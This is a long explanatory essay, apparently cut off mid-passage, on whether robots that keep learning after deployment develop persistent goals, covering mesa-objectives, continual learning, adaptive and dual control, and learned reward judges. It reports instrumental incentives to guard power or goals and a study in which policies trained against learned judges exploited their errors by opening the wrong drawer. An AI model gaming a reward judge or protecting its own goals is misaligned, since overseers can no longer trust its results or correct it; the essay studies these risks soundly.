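# Whether robots that keep learning on the job acquire persistent objectives

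## What does it mean for a robot to learn on the job?

A robot learns on the job when its experience at work makes a lasting change in how it acts. Most learning machines do not do this. Developers train them in simulation or from human demonstrations, then stop the training before deployment. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this pattern "train-then-fix" in *Position*. Roboticists would like machines that keep adapting to their surroundings after deployment. AI safety researchers also ask whether a machine that never stops learning must have a persistent goal, and whether such a goal would give it reasons to guard its workspace, its power supply or the goal itself.

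An imaginary robot arm packs boxes all day in a warehouse. It lifts an item out of a bin, sets it in a carton and presses the contents down so that the lid will close. Over the months, the products and lighting change, and wear loosens the arm's joints. Similar robots are already at work. *Nomagic's new AI lab headed by former Google DeepMind researcher claims success* (Kahn, 2026) reports on robots that pack customer orders in a logistics warehouse. Physical Intelligence (2026), a company that builds general-purpose robot models, published an account by its partner Ultra of a robot that packed real orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy, by the companies' own figure. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a pair of arms at a Siemens factory in Erlangen that were assigned to put bags of accessories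 into cartons already holding the main product.

### Policies and training signals

The arm's next action depends on the robot's policy, the function that turns what the robot senses into an action. The policy is usually a neural network, and its weights, the numbers inside it, determine how it responds. Many recent robots use a vision-language-action model, a large policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. In *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026), a study of 96 robots, the policy has the form π(A | o, g), with weights θ. Given the camera images and joint readings o and the instruction g, it assigns a probability to each short sequence of movements A.

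A learning rule uses a training signal to determine which way to change the weights. One such signal is a reward, a single number that scores what has just happened. Learning by trial and error from rewards is called reinforcement learning. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's (2018) textbook on the subject, suggests giving an arm much like the packer a reward of +1 for every object it picks up and places, and a small negative reward at each moment for jerky motion.

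Other signals are quite different. The Siemens arms learned from movements that people had made by remote control, so their signal was the difference between the network's movement and the person's. In *Learning from Fleet Experience*, operators label each attempt by its outcome and don't supply correct movements. The label determines what should improve, but not how the learning rule should use it.

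A robot can change its behaviour without a learning rule. If the packer fumbles a carton, sees that it has moved and reaches again, it has adapted in context, drawing on memory or recent observation while its weights stay the same. Present systems have a limited ability to adapt this way. People at the Siemens station would shake a bag to make its contents sink to the bottom, but Zhu and colleagues had to drop that motion, partly because the policy had no memory and struggled to reproduce repetitive movements.

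### Episodes and continuing tasks

An episode is one bounded attempt at a task. In the Siemens evaluations, each episode involved one bag and lasted at most one minute, and the bag came out of the bin at the end whether or not the attempt had succeeded. A reset normally returns the workspace to a starting state between episodes. In the textbook definition, the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. At real workstations, one episode can affect the next. Each Siemens trial began with a pile of 30 bags and ran until the bin was empty, so an arm that disturbed the pile on one attempt could leave a harder pile for the next.

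A continuing task has no built-in end, so the learning rule works on the sum or average of an ongoing stream of rewards (usually with later rewards counting for less, since an endless sum could be infinite). Sutton and Barto give "a robot with a long life span" as a natural case. They also show that the same physical job can be treated as either episodic or continuing. A cart that keeps a pole upright can receive +1 for every step until the pole falls, which ends the episode. Or it can receive −1 at each fall and nothing otherwise, for as long as the machine runs. The packer's designers therefore choose whether its task is a continuing one. Even if it works all day, they might equally treat each of several thousand cartons as a separate episode.

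Deployment begins when the trained policy is put to work where its decisions matter. On-the-job learning means lasting changes to the policy that come from experience during deployment. This learning can happen outside the robot. For example, people step in when Ultra's robots get into difficulty, and Physical Intelligence uses the resulting data for its next model. One of these robot arms may run on the same weights all week while training happens on computers elsewhere.

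### Three meanings of "objective"

Suppose a camera over the packing station produces a reward of 1 whenever a carton's lid lies flat. The learning rule improves the expected number of flat lids that the camera registers. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls this quantity the base objective. It belongs to the training process, and an engineer can read it in the code without looking at the arm.

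To find out which outcome the arm's behaviour steers toward, one has to watch which result it still reaches when the carton is moved or the item is buried under two others. Hubinger and colleagues call this outcome the behavioural objective. They concede that everything has one in a trivial sense, since even a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. The concept becomes useful when a system reaches the same result by different routes.

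That result may not be the one the designers rewarded. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may head for either, because its training never separated the two goals. The packer's camera likewise scores a flat lid on an empty carton as highly as a flat lid on a full one. If the arm has only ever encountered full bins, nobody has had a chance to learn whether it aims for flat lids alone or for full cartons with flat lids.

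Whether a policy represents a goal and uses it in planning depends on the policy's internal structure. To have such a goal, the packer's network would need to run some kind of search, in which it predicts where several possible movements would lead, scores the predictions against a standard and picks the best. Hubinger and colleagues call that standard the mesa-objective. Their example of a system without one is a bottle cap, which holds water in because a designer optimised it to, not because it runs a search of its own. An arm might likewise pack thousands of cartons using trained responses and no search, and someone who only counted cartons could not tell. In 2019 the same researchers called the conditions under which training produces such a search "very poorly understood", and they left open whether a system needs search to act coherently toward a goal.

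A persistent objective is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers toward across tasks and over time, whether or not anyone asks for it. If the camera stays over the station for five years, the signal is persistent, but whether the arm has a persistent objective depends on what it does when there are no orders to pack.

The dispute is about whether the quantity in the learning rule produces either of the other two things. Standard terminology tends to obscure this question. Sutton and Barto write in their book's *Introduction* that a reward signal "defines the goal" of a reinforcement learning problem, and that the agent's sole objective is to maximise its total reward. This is a harmless way to pose a mathematical problem, but it is a substantial claim if read as a prediction about a trained network, and Turner (2022) denies that claim in *Reward is not the optimization target*. He argues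 that a reward for picking up trash strengthens whatever routines were running when the trash got picked up, such as recognising trash and moving toward it, and that the network need not come to value the reward. Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* offers a way to study individual cases by tracing what would cause training to select a given pattern of computation and what that pattern would then cause.

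### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting persistent objectives in a robot like the packer runs as follows.

1. A robot in an open, changing environment has to go on adapting after deployment.
2. Adapting requires a standing signal of what counts as better.
3. A standing signal of this kind is a persistent goal of the robot.
4. A persistent goal brings instrumental incentives, such as reasons to keep its workspace, its power and the goal itself intact.

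A robot would not need to keep learning if a frozen policy were good enough. Behdin and colleagues, who defend continual learning, concede that a checkers program that has provably solved the game has nothing left to gain from it. In a warehouse, a frozen policy could be good enough if its original training had covered every situation that later arose at the station, or if adaptation in context handled the rest. The firm can also make the environment less variable, as the engineers at Erlangen did by adding light panels and fixtures that kept the carton and the bin in place. Wear in the joints is harder to control, and it is one of the reasons Behdin and colleagues give for thinking that even a repetitive industrial arm faces a changing world.

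Behdin and colleagues write that where reward is absent entirely, "there is nothing to learn from". But the second step requires a *standing* signal, which is a stronger condition. That step would be false if the packer could keep up using intermittent signals, such as a batch of demonstrations in March and a set of corrections in June with nothing in between. It would also need restating if the signal's content kept changing. Behdin and colleagues expect the reward to shift as the people in charge revise their priorities or safety rules, in which case the robot would have a standing channel for feedback, but the standard it was held to would change over time.

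The step from signal to goal fails if training can shape the weights without producing a policy that steers toward what the signal measures. Turner holds that it can, and Drexler (2019) likewise holds in *Reframing Superintelligence* that reinforcement learning systems do not seek their rewards. Even if training does produce a goal, the goal may not persist. The arm might steer stubbornly toward closing the carton in front of it but have no goal that covers later ones. Its goal would then lapse with each carton, even though the signal that trained it was permanent.

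An instrumental incentive is a reason to bring something about because it helps achieve some other objective. Sutton and Barto give the example of a robot that collects empty drink cans around an office. It receives +1 for each can, 0 for driving back to the charger, and −3 if its battery runs flat and somebody has to rescue it. Suppose, with numbers chosen for illustration, that a search on a low battery is equally likely to bring in two cans or end in a flat battery. The search is then worth −0.5 on average (half of 2 minus half of 3), while recharging scores 0 and leaves the robot ready for a full search. The robot therefore has a reason to recharge, even though recharging earns no reward itself, because a flat battery would lower its score.

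In this example, the reason would disappear if the penalty for a rescue were zero. A rescued robot in the textbook's model comes back fully charged, as if it had driven to the charger, so it would then lose nothing by continuing to search. Whether the packer loses anything in a power cut depends on its objective. Every hour switched off is a loss if the objective is to maximize cartons packed per year, but a power cut between cartons doesn't matter if the objective is only to pack the current carton.

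So the last step would be false for goals that end before self-protection could help achieve them. It would also fail in practice for a robot that had no way to affect its power or training, or whose policy had never learned how these bear on its objective, since a robot can have an incentive without acting on it. Drexler accepts that a wide range of goals lead to subgoals of this sort, but denies that all do. His later essay *The Resource Frame* adds that evolution worked on whole animals, which had to survive to pass anything on, whereas developers select network parameters for how well they perform a task.

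### The rival proposal

Those who doubt the argument propose keeping the robot's weights fixed while it works and updating them between tasks, under human supervision. People gather records of what went wrong, train a new version, test it, and put it on the robots if it passes. The people who run the process still decide what counts as better. Drexler's broader picture of AI as a set of bounded services is compatible with this, since he holds that open-ended learning can develop skills which are then applied to bounded tasks.

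The Siemens project ran roughly this way for about two weeks on the factory floor. Zhu and colleagues collected 693 episodes under simplified conditions, 199 with one simplification removed, 1,401 in the full production setting, and 242 that showed the arms how to recover from mistakes. They reviewed every episode by hand and threw out the faulty ones, less than 5% of the data. They moved on to the next round only once the policy succeeded in at least 70% of its evaluation attempts. The final success rate fell short of their hopes, so the project is better evidence that the procedure is workable than that it is sufficient.

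*Learning While Deploying* (2026) describes a fleet of robots that share one policy. The system improves the policy using both the robots' own attempts and people's interventions, then redeploys it. The paper reports an average success rate of 95% for this policy. The system uses reinforcement learning throughout, so a reward signal and human involvement can be part of the same training loop.

Behdin and colleagues object to the rival proposal of freezing a policy and retraining it periodically. A frozen policy gets worse until somebody notices, retraining restores it, and then it declines again, so performance follows a sawtooth pattern over time. They accept that periodic retraining is a legitimate learning rule, but they object that when people run it from outside, the robot can improve only when and how those people know to improve it. They would rather have a learner that decides for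 itself when and how to update its policy. Drexler would keep that decision with people. The two sides disagree most about this, since both expect the packer's weights to change.

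## Does a deployed robot need to keep learning?

Behdin and colleagues describe four ways the packer's work can change after deployment. The robot's own actions change what it faces next, as with the disturbed pile of bags at Erlangen. Outside causes, such as ageing hardware or a change of season, alter how things respond to the robot. The people in charge may want something different. And some situations will be new, because no finite period of training could include everything the robot later encounters.

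The paper's robotic example, a repetitive industrial arm whose accuracy drifts as its joints wear, is an illustration with no measurements from a real arm. Both commercial successes it describes are software. Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day, and its developers can collect data and release a new version within two hours. Lyft's system for matching riders with drivers learns from matches as they happen and brings in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue. So learning after deployment can be worthwhile where feedback is plentiful and easy to collect. A packing arm gets far less feedback, since it closes perhaps a few thousand cartons a day, and it can break things when it tries something new.

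Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to "measurable deployment", in which a trustworthy reward is still available after the system is deployed. They accept that this condition may not hold. A manufacturer can thoroughly score a robot vacuum cleaner's performance in the factory, but feedback in a home is sporadic at best.

### The Rusting Pendulum

Their experiment takes place in simulation. A rod hangs from a hinge, and the learner has to swing it upright and hold it there by choosing a torque at each step. The reward is always negative and comes closer to zero as the rod becomes more upright and still. To imitate rust, Behdin and colleagues added friction that grows roughly with the square of time. In simplified notation, the rod's speed ω changes at each step to

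ω′ = ω + (G + T − bω)Δt

where G is the effect of gravity, T the effect of the chosen torque, b the amount of friction and Δt the length of the step.

One learner kept updating its policy through a single episode of 250,000 steps. Every 30,000 steps, the researchers saved a copy of the policy and ran it without further updates. On an ordinary pendulum, the later copies did as well as the learner that kept updating, because the best policy there never changes. On the rusting pendulum, the copies got worse because at low friction they had never learned the larger torques that a stiff hinge needs. The same trend appeared across 30 runs. Behdin and colleagues add that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

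The frozen copies had a handicap, however. Each one chose its torque from the rod's current position and speed, with no memory of what had just happened. Rearranging the equation gives

b = (G + T − (ω′ − ω)/Δt) / ω

so a policy that remembered its last torque, and the speeds before and after it, could work out the friction from a single step, provided that the rod was moving. It would need no reward to do so. If it had also practised in simulation at many levels of friction, it might have kept the rod upright with its weights fixed. The experiment does not include a policy of this kind. It is good evidence that a frozen policy without memory falls behind as a hinge rusts, but it doesn't show that the weights had to change.

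### What it means never to stop learning

The theoretical case starts from a definition by Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, which calls a problem continual if "the best agents never stop learning". They make this precise using a set of policies called a basis, for example every possible setting of the weights in a certain network. After each experience, a learning rule picks one member of the basis. An agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it always behaves like the same member. A problem is continual if no optimal agent ever stops learning in this sense.

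Abel and colleagues compared two versions of a standard learning method in ten grid worlds that share the same squares but have different walls and rewards. At every step there was a 1 in 1,000 chance that the current world would be replaced by another, and the agent could see only which square it was on. One version always corrected its estimates by the same fraction of each error, while the other made smaller and smaller corrections until its estimates settled. Over 250 runs, the version that kept learning earned more reward, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

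Whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis. Abel and colleagues prove that, except in a special case, a continual problem stops being continual under some other basis. If the basis for the grid worlds contains only policies that look at the current square, the best agent has to keep switching between them. Adding policies that remember which walls the agent has recently bumped into might let a single fixed policy recognise the current world and act accordingly. Abel and colleagues reply that the basis is not arbitrary in practice, since engineers choose an architecture and have limited computing power. That is fair, but many robot architectures now include memory. Behdin and colleagues also grant that adaptation in context can in principle count as a learning rule, and they leave open whether a finite memory is enough.

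Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's Big World Hypothesis (2024) is the reason to expect real problems to require continual learning. It holds that the world is far more complex than any agent in it, so an agent can only approximate the world and has to keep revising its approximations. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) add that a real agent can never return to exactly the same state, and they conclude that researchers should stop treating a finished policy as the goal of learning. Sutton and Javed have since founded a company to build agents that learn continuously (Sequoia Capital, *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*), which gives them a commercial stake in the idea.

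Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023) argue in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that limited capacity can make continued learning worthwhile even in a world that never changes. If the packer's network were too small to hold good grasps for every product in the warehouse, it might do best to relearn this week's products and forget last week's. A bigger network would remove that need. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) try to show in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* that no increase in size removes every need to keep learning. They model an agent as a small part of the computation that makes up its environment. In their model, the environment always has more capacity than the agent, so any agent that stops learning does worse than it could.

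However, their result depends on what they ask the agent to maximise, which they call interactivity. It rewards behaviour that grows more complex while staying predictable from past experience. In their experiments, the score is the reduction in prediction error that comes from continuing to learn, so an agent that has stopped learning scores zero by definition. A warehouse owner wants closed cartons and may be content with a policy that is good rather than optimal. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that real deployments have acceptable ranges of performance, and that one could count an agent as having stopped learning if it stays close enough to a fixed policy. The Big World Hypothesis may well be true of the world as a whole but have little bearing on a single packing station.

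### How a frozen policy adapts

*Rapid Motor Adaptation*, or *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021), showed how much a robot could adjust with its network weights fixed. The four-legged robot weighed about 12 kg and was trained entirely in simulation, where a programmer can look up facts unavailable to a real robot.

In the first stage, the simulator supplied 17 numbers describing the conditions: the load and its position, the strength of each of the 12 motors, and the ground's friction and height. One network compressed these into eight numbers, called z. A second network, the policy, used z, the robot's current state and its previous action to choose the next position for each joint. Reinforcement learning trained the two networks together, rewarding forward movement and penalizing wasteful or jerky motion. As a result, z came to represent how the conditions should affect the robot's walk,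 but didn't have to describe them accurately otherwise.

A real robot has no simulator to tell it the friction, so the second stage trained another network, the adaptation module, to estimate z from recent movement:

ẑ = φ(the last 50 states and actions)

Fifty steps is half a second. The estimate is possible because a joint responds differently to the same command under a heavy load or on slippery ground, and the size and pattern of the difference help identify the cause. The simulator supplied the correct z, so the module learned by reducing the squared error between its estimate, ẑ, and z. Kumar and colleagues collected the training data while the simulated robot walked using the module's own poor early estimates, so the data included stumbles as well as smooth walking.

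Once the real robot started walking, its weights stayed fixed and it received no reward. The module produced a new estimate, ẑ, ten times a second, and the policy chose a new action a hundred times a second. When the robot walked on an oily plastic sheet with plastic over its feet, parts of ẑ shifted as the feet began to slip and stayed shifted while the ground remained slippery. The robot got across in 90% of runs. In simulated tests where conditions could change mid-walk, RMA succeeded 73.5% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the same policy without the adaptation module and 76.2% for a policy that received the true z. Another method, which used test runs to search for a z that earned more reward, needed 40,000 samples and succeeded 41.7% of the time, because the conditions kept changing before it could adapt.

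The second step of the argument for persistent objectives is that adapting requires a standing signal of what counts as better. RMA needed such a signal during training, but once deployed it needed only evidence of what the ground and the load were like to adapt.

RMA's memory covers half a second. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) extended this to about 18 seconds and let the memory carry over from one attempt to the next. They trained one policy on randomly generated simulated robots and scored it on total reward across several attempts, so that learning from a fall could raise its score. They then tested it in simulation on ten robot models that were not used in training. On a scale where 1 means reaching the goal, it averaged 0.96 initially and 0.98 after five seconds of practice, compared with 0.99 for policies trained specifically for each robot.

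On real machines, the same policy learned within two or three seconds to walk with a locked knee. It took seven or eight seconds to find a way to walk after the researchers cut off the robot's lower legs. A robot balancing on two legs without ankle motors fell on its first attempt and walked stably on its third. The policy's weights did not change during any of these tests. Liu and colleagues present these as demonstrations and don't give success rates. They also had to design the range of simulated robots by hand, and training took about 500 times as much computation as training a policy for one robot.

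Walking is easier to simulate than packing, where bags fold and items catch on each other. Still, researchers have applied related methods to robot hands and arms. *DexFormer* (2026) describes a policy that infers the mechanics of an unfamiliar hand from its recent movements. *MEM* (2026) describes adding memory to a vision-language-action model and testing it on chopsticks lying on a table of unfamiliar height and on fridges whose doors might open either way. Policies without memory repeated the same failed attempt, while those with memory tried a different height or pulled the other way. The policies with memory adapted this way only after developers had trained them on examples in which a person corrected a failure.

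A longer record of the past isn't enough by itself. In *HELM* (2026), letting a model see more of its history raised its success rate on a benchmark of long manipulation tasks by only 5.4 percentage points. Adding a searchable memory, a network that predicts failures, and a way to go back and try again raised the rate from 58.4% to 81.5%. Storing every camera frame also takes more time and computing resources as a task goes on. The robot in *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) instead keeps a running summary in words, which helps it track its progress and recover from simple failures.

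How well a frozen policy works in a new place depends on how much that place differs from its training data. *MemoryVLA++* (2026) reports only minor drops in performance on two long tasks, including clearing a restaurant table, when the researchers changed the lighting, background, objects and containers. That is encouraging for robots in a warehouse where shelves get rearranged, but an unfamiliar home can differ in all these respects at once, and in layout too. Ultra's robot worked a full shift of packing, which is some evidence about performance over hours but not over months.

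A frozen policy can fail when changes are larger. *Efficient Morphology-Aware Policy Transfer to New Embodiments* (2025) compares policies before and after further training on six unfamiliar robot bodies in an obstacle-avoidance task. Before further training, the policies earned between 7% and 69% of the reward they earned afterward. LocoFormer did far better on new bodies, so a low score may reflect overly narrow original training rather than a need to change the weights for every new body. But for a firm that already has a narrow policy and a new robot, further training may be much cheaper than starting again with a broader policy.

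### How soon must the weights change?

When a grasp slips, the packer has a fraction of a second to respond. Collecting experience, scoring it and retraining would take far too long, so the packer has to respond from recent touch, movement and vision. RMA solves this kind of problem with fixed weights, but some newer systems do modify the policy itself at this speed. *MorphAct* (2026) generates policy updates from the current observation and the robot's state, and reports 97.2% success, against 87.5% for a version that generated its updates from one fixed condition. *M²AdaptVLA* (2026) describes a robot that uses prediction to adapt while it works and copes better with changed contact conditions as a result. These systems make it harder to distinguish adapting in context from changing the policy. Whether a change lasts matters more than that distinction for the question of persistent objectives,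 and an update that depends on the current observation can disappear when the observation changes.

A new product allows more time. If it resembles products from training, the frozen policy may handle it immediately or after a failed grasp or two. If it is a floppy bag that needs a motion the arm has never learned, memory of recent attempts won't supply that motion, and somebody will probably have to change the weights. That update can usually be done overnight or over several days, since a warehouse tends to know what it is about to stock and people can pack the awkward item in the meantime. If the owner wants something new, such as fragile items packed last, a vision-language-action model might need only a new sentence in its instructions, provided that the policy can already follow it.

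The months of wear that Behdin and colleagues stress need not require months of memory, because wear affects how a joint moves every time it is used. Half a second of movement can reveal how the joint responds today. If training covered that degree of wear, the weights may never have to change. If it didn't, an occasional update should be enough, since wear that takes months to build up adds little between updates. Kumar, Marklund and colleagues object to retraining a model from scratch every month, but on the grounds that it wastes earlier computation.

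A robot urgently needs lasting changes to its weights when its surroundings change quickly, in a way that training didn't cover, and nobody can help. Behdin and colleagues mention the exploration of other planets, where human knowledge may be a poor guide. A packing arm that meets something it can't handle can stop and wait for a person.

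## What signal does a robot learn from, and must it be a reward?

When a packing robot's weights have to change to handle a new floppy bag, the learning rule needs a signal that shows which changes are improvements. That signal doesn't have to be a reward. A reward only scores what the robot did, whereas an error also gives the size and direction of the mistake, and a human correction shows a better movement. The signals in use also differ in where they come from and how long they last.

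| Signal | Who or what supplies it | How long it stands | How the robot's actions can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking error | Sensors, compared with a response that engineers specify | At every moment the controller runs | By moving closer to the specified response |
| Prediction error | Sensors, compared with a model's forecast | For as long as the model keeps learning | By entering familiar or unfamiliar situations |
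| Human correction | A person who takes over or demonstrates | While somebody attends, though recordings can be reused | By getting into situations where people step in |
| Success label from a person | Somebody who watches the attempt or a video of it | One label per attempt, while people keep labelling | By succeeding, or by looking successful |
| Learned judge of success | A network that compares camera images with the instruction | Indefinitely, with nobody present | By succeeding, or by producing images that score well |
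| Curiosity-type reward | A program that measures novelty or uncertainty | Indefinitely, though it shrinks as things become familiar | By seeking out the unfamiliar |

The robot's actions can change every one of these signals, so this influence isn't enough to show that a robot has a lasting goal. It matters more whether anything selects actions for their effect on later signals.

### A permanent signal without plans

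Adaptive control, a branch of engineering that emerged in the 1960s, adjusts a controller while the machine is running. In one common version, engineers specify how the machine should respond to each command. The tracking error is the difference between the actual response and the specified one. An early method, the MIT rule, appears in lecture slides by Bernhardsson and Åström, in *Adaptive Control*, as

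dθ/dt = −γ e ∂e/∂θ

where θ is the adjustable setting, e the tracking error, γ the speed of adaptation, and ∂e/∂θ the change in the error when the setting changes slightly. The rule always moves θ in the direction that reduces the present squared error.

Suppose that one of the packer's joints should turn at 2 degrees per second for each unit of command, u. Its motor turns at k degrees per second for each unit of input, and nobody knows k. The controller multiplies the command by a gain θ, so the joint turns at y = kθu, while the desired speed is yₘ = 2u. The slope ∂e/∂θ is ku, which depends on the unknown k but is proportional to yₘ. An exercise from LTH, the engineering faculty at Lund University, therefore uses the simpler rule dθ/dt = −γ e yₘ. With γ = 1 and an update every quarter of a second, the rule becomes

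new θ = θ − 0.25 × e × yₘ, where e = y − yₘ

Let k be 1, hold the command at 1, ignore the joint's inertia and start with a gain of 1:

- At θ = 1, the joint turns at 1 instead of 2, so e = −1 and the new gain is 1.5.
- At θ = 1.5, e = −0.5 and the new gain is 1.75.
- At θ = 1.75, e = −0.25 and the new gain is 1.875.

The gain approaches 2, which produces the right speed. If wear then reduces k to 0.8, the error becomes −0.4 and the gain rises again, through 2.2, 2.32 and 2.392, toward 2.5.

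The controller uses this signal for as long as it runs, and its adjustments last, but each update depends only on the present error and command. If the command is zero, the joint and the specified response both stay still, so the error is zero and the gain doesn't change, however wrong it is. The rule never sends a test command to check the gain. It also doesn't favor keeping the joint powered, because errors after a shutdown play no part in the update.

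A rule without plans can still behave badly. If the command in this example were 2, the gain would alternate between 1 and 3 forever. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes how engineers turned from simple gradient descent to rules built around a Lyapunov function, an energy-like measure that should fall as the machine settles. Such rules often keep the tracking error small without finding the machine's true parameters. Vernade, Eberhard and colleagues (2026) count this as a notable achievement of the field in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control*.

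They also combined adaptive control with reinforcement learning on a simulated running robot. They first used rewards to train a policy that chose joint angles, then fixed its weights. After 200,000 further steps, they halved the damping in every joint, as lubrication might, and the robot ran much worse under the fixed policy. A small adaptive controller underneath the policy adjusted one gain per joint and restored most of the original movement, so the robot could run well again with the same policy.

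The controller learned from prediction error. Vernade and colleagues had fitted a simple model to data from earlier operation, and the controller compared each joint's next position and speed with the model's forecast. It used no reward to adapt to the new damping. This is only one simulated demonstration, and the method lost its theoretical guarantees with the change to prediction error, but it shows that on-the-job learning does not require a reward.

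Training a larger world model on prediction error improves its forecasts but doesn't determine which forecast outcome the robot should bring about. A planner that uses the model needs a reward or some other standard to choose among the outcomes.

### Dual control

In 1960 Alexander Feldbaum described a controller that acts partly to learn. *Dual Control for Approximate Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (Klenske and Hennig, 2015) explains that adaptive control uses only past observations, while Feldbaum's dual control also considers what future observations will reveal. A dual controller can therefore accept a worse result now to get information that will be useful later.

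Bar-Shalom and Tse (1976), in *Caution, Probing, and the Value of Information*, simulated a case with just two decisions. The controller should keep a number x near zero, and each push u changes it according to

x′ = 0.7x + bu + 3.5 + noise

The effect of a push, b, is unknown, with a best estimate of zero and a variance of 0.5, so a push may move x in either direction. The penalty is the sum of the squared distances of x from zero, plus a term for pushing. A controller that treats the best estimate as certain calculates that pushing has no benefit, so it doesn't push. It therefore learns nothing about b and doesn't push the second time either. Its average penalty was 24.10.

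A push would have revealed something. For systems of this kind, Klenske and Hennig give the variance of b after a push as

new variance = σ²Q / (u²σ² + Q)

where σ² is the old variance and Q is the variance of the noise, here 0.2. With no push, the variance stays at 0.5. A push of 1.67 reduces it to about 0.06. That push adds roughly 1 to the expected cost of the first step, but the controller can then push in the right direction on the second. Bar-Shalom and Tse found that 1.67 was about the best first push, and it brought the average cost down to 17.60. Their approximate dual controller pushed rather too hard, at 2.40, and averaged 18.70.

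Greater uncertainty can also make a controller push less, as Klenske and Hennig describe. If such a cautious controller is uncertain enough, it barely acts, so it never learns enough to start acting. This caution is the best policy when only one decision remains, because anything learned by probing would come too late to be useful. Even with more decisions left, probing may not help much. In the other six cases that Bar-Shalom and Tse simulated, caution outweighed probing.

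A controller probes on purpose only when its own future learning enters the quantity it optimises. The kind of signal doesn't determine whether this happens. In *Real-Time Auto-Optimization in Unknown Environments via Structure-Exploiting Dual Control* (2026), the objective is an expected tracking error with two parts: the distance from the estimated best operating point and the uncertainty about where that point is. The controller has to probe to reduce that uncertainty, even though the objective includes no separate reward for probing.

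The controller has a modest instrumental incentive to probe in this way. The push worsens immediate performance, and the controller makes it only because the information helps later. The incentive comes from planning ahead, which the MIT rule never does, even though its signal is permanent. If the packer's learning rule only corrected present errors, its permanent signal would create no such incentive.

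### Curiosity-type rewards

*Optimistic Online LQR via Intrinsic Rewards* (2026) points out that calculating the best dual controller is intractable in general. For a class of simple linear systems, the paper keeps the calculation manageable by adding an exploration bonus to the ordinary objective. Vernade and colleagues mention similar rewards in neural network systems, based on prediction error or how novel a state is.

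Prediction error can serve two opposite purposes. A robot can use it as an error signal to change its model so that its forecasts improve, or as a curiosity reward that strengthens the actions that led to bad forecasts.

A dual controller gains nothing from probing once better knowledge would no longer improve its performance. A curiosity bonus, by contrast, rewards novelty whether or not the information is useful. The packing robot might earn a larger bonus by tipping an item back out of a carton than by closing the lid, and it could keep earning the bonus when there were no orders. The bonus would shrink as the station became familiar, but each new product would bring some of it back. Of the signals in the table, this one comes closest to rewarding an interest in the workspace that outlasts any particular order. However, developers can switch it off before deployment, and a packing firm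 would have good reason to do so.

Klenske and Hennig add that simple bonuses can work well when a problem restarts repeatedly under unchanged conditions. But during one continuous run, nobody returns the machine to a known state, so a careless experiment may do damage that the machine can't undo.

### Corrections and labels from people

A person's corrections can train a policy without any reward, as the demonstrations at Erlangen did. This signal stops when the person leaves. Success labels also need people, but they work as rewards. Robot fleets already use both.

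Developers often combine human input with automatic feedback. *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from Shanghai AI Lab, describes a network called VLAC that uses pairs of images and an instruction to estimate how much progress the robot has made and whether it has finished. On four real tasks, the success rate rose from about 30% to about 90% within 200 attempts. Human intervention made learning a further 50% more efficient and raised the final success rate to as much as 100%.

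*RoboReward* (2026) trained a real robot arm using rewards from a learned judge instead of human scores. The arm's success rate rose from 5% to 50% at picking up and placing a toy monkey, and from 10% to 80% at opening a drawer. This closed much, but not all, of the gap to training on human rewards. These results make a standing reward practical where nobody could watch every attempt.

### How reliable are learned judges?

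The best judges do well on recorded attempts. *TOPReward* (2026) compares several judges on 150 successful and 129 failed robot attempts by ROC-AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen success higher than a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would get 0.5, and the judges ranged from 0.73 to 0.97.

These judges make different kinds of mistakes, though. In tests reported by *Robometer* (2026), which introduces a judge of that name, the general-purpose model GPT-5-mini passed many failed or poor attempts as successes, while VLAC often failed good ones. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) warns that judges often report success too early, and that these false positives can lead a policy toward states that only look successful. Rewording the instruction can also change the score of an identical attempt, a problem that *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*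 (2026) examines. Failures make up 54% of the recorded attempts in *FailBench* (2026), a benchmark for judges. Its builders favoured natural failures over staged ones because deployed judges will encounter natural ones.

Testing a judge on recordings can miss what happens when a policy trains against it. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot was asked to open the middle of three drawers while the top one was partly open. The starting policy succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the top drawer instead in 14.1%. Five training runs with the judge Robometer as the reward raised success by 10.2 percentage points, but wrong-drawer failures also rose by 10.9 points. When the simulator supplied the reward, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures hardly changed. Training with a second judge, RoboReward-8B, increased both successes and wrong-drawer failures.

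The effect also appeared on a physical arm. In 120 trials per condition, wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% with the starting policy to 24.2% with policies trained against Robometer, compared with 10.0% for policies trained on the simulator's reward. No learning took place during these trials, so the arm was not reacting to a score. Training had made the wrong movement more likely, which is enough to explain the result without assuming that the policy valued the judge's approval.

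### Why success and failure rose together

Robometer gave real successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61. The average over all attempts was only 0.32, because most failures made little progress. Luo and colleagues explain the outcome with a standard formula for training that penalises a policy for moving far from its starting point. After such training, the probability of each attempt is proportional to

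old probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the judge's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. With a strong penalty, any outcome that scores above the average becomes more common.

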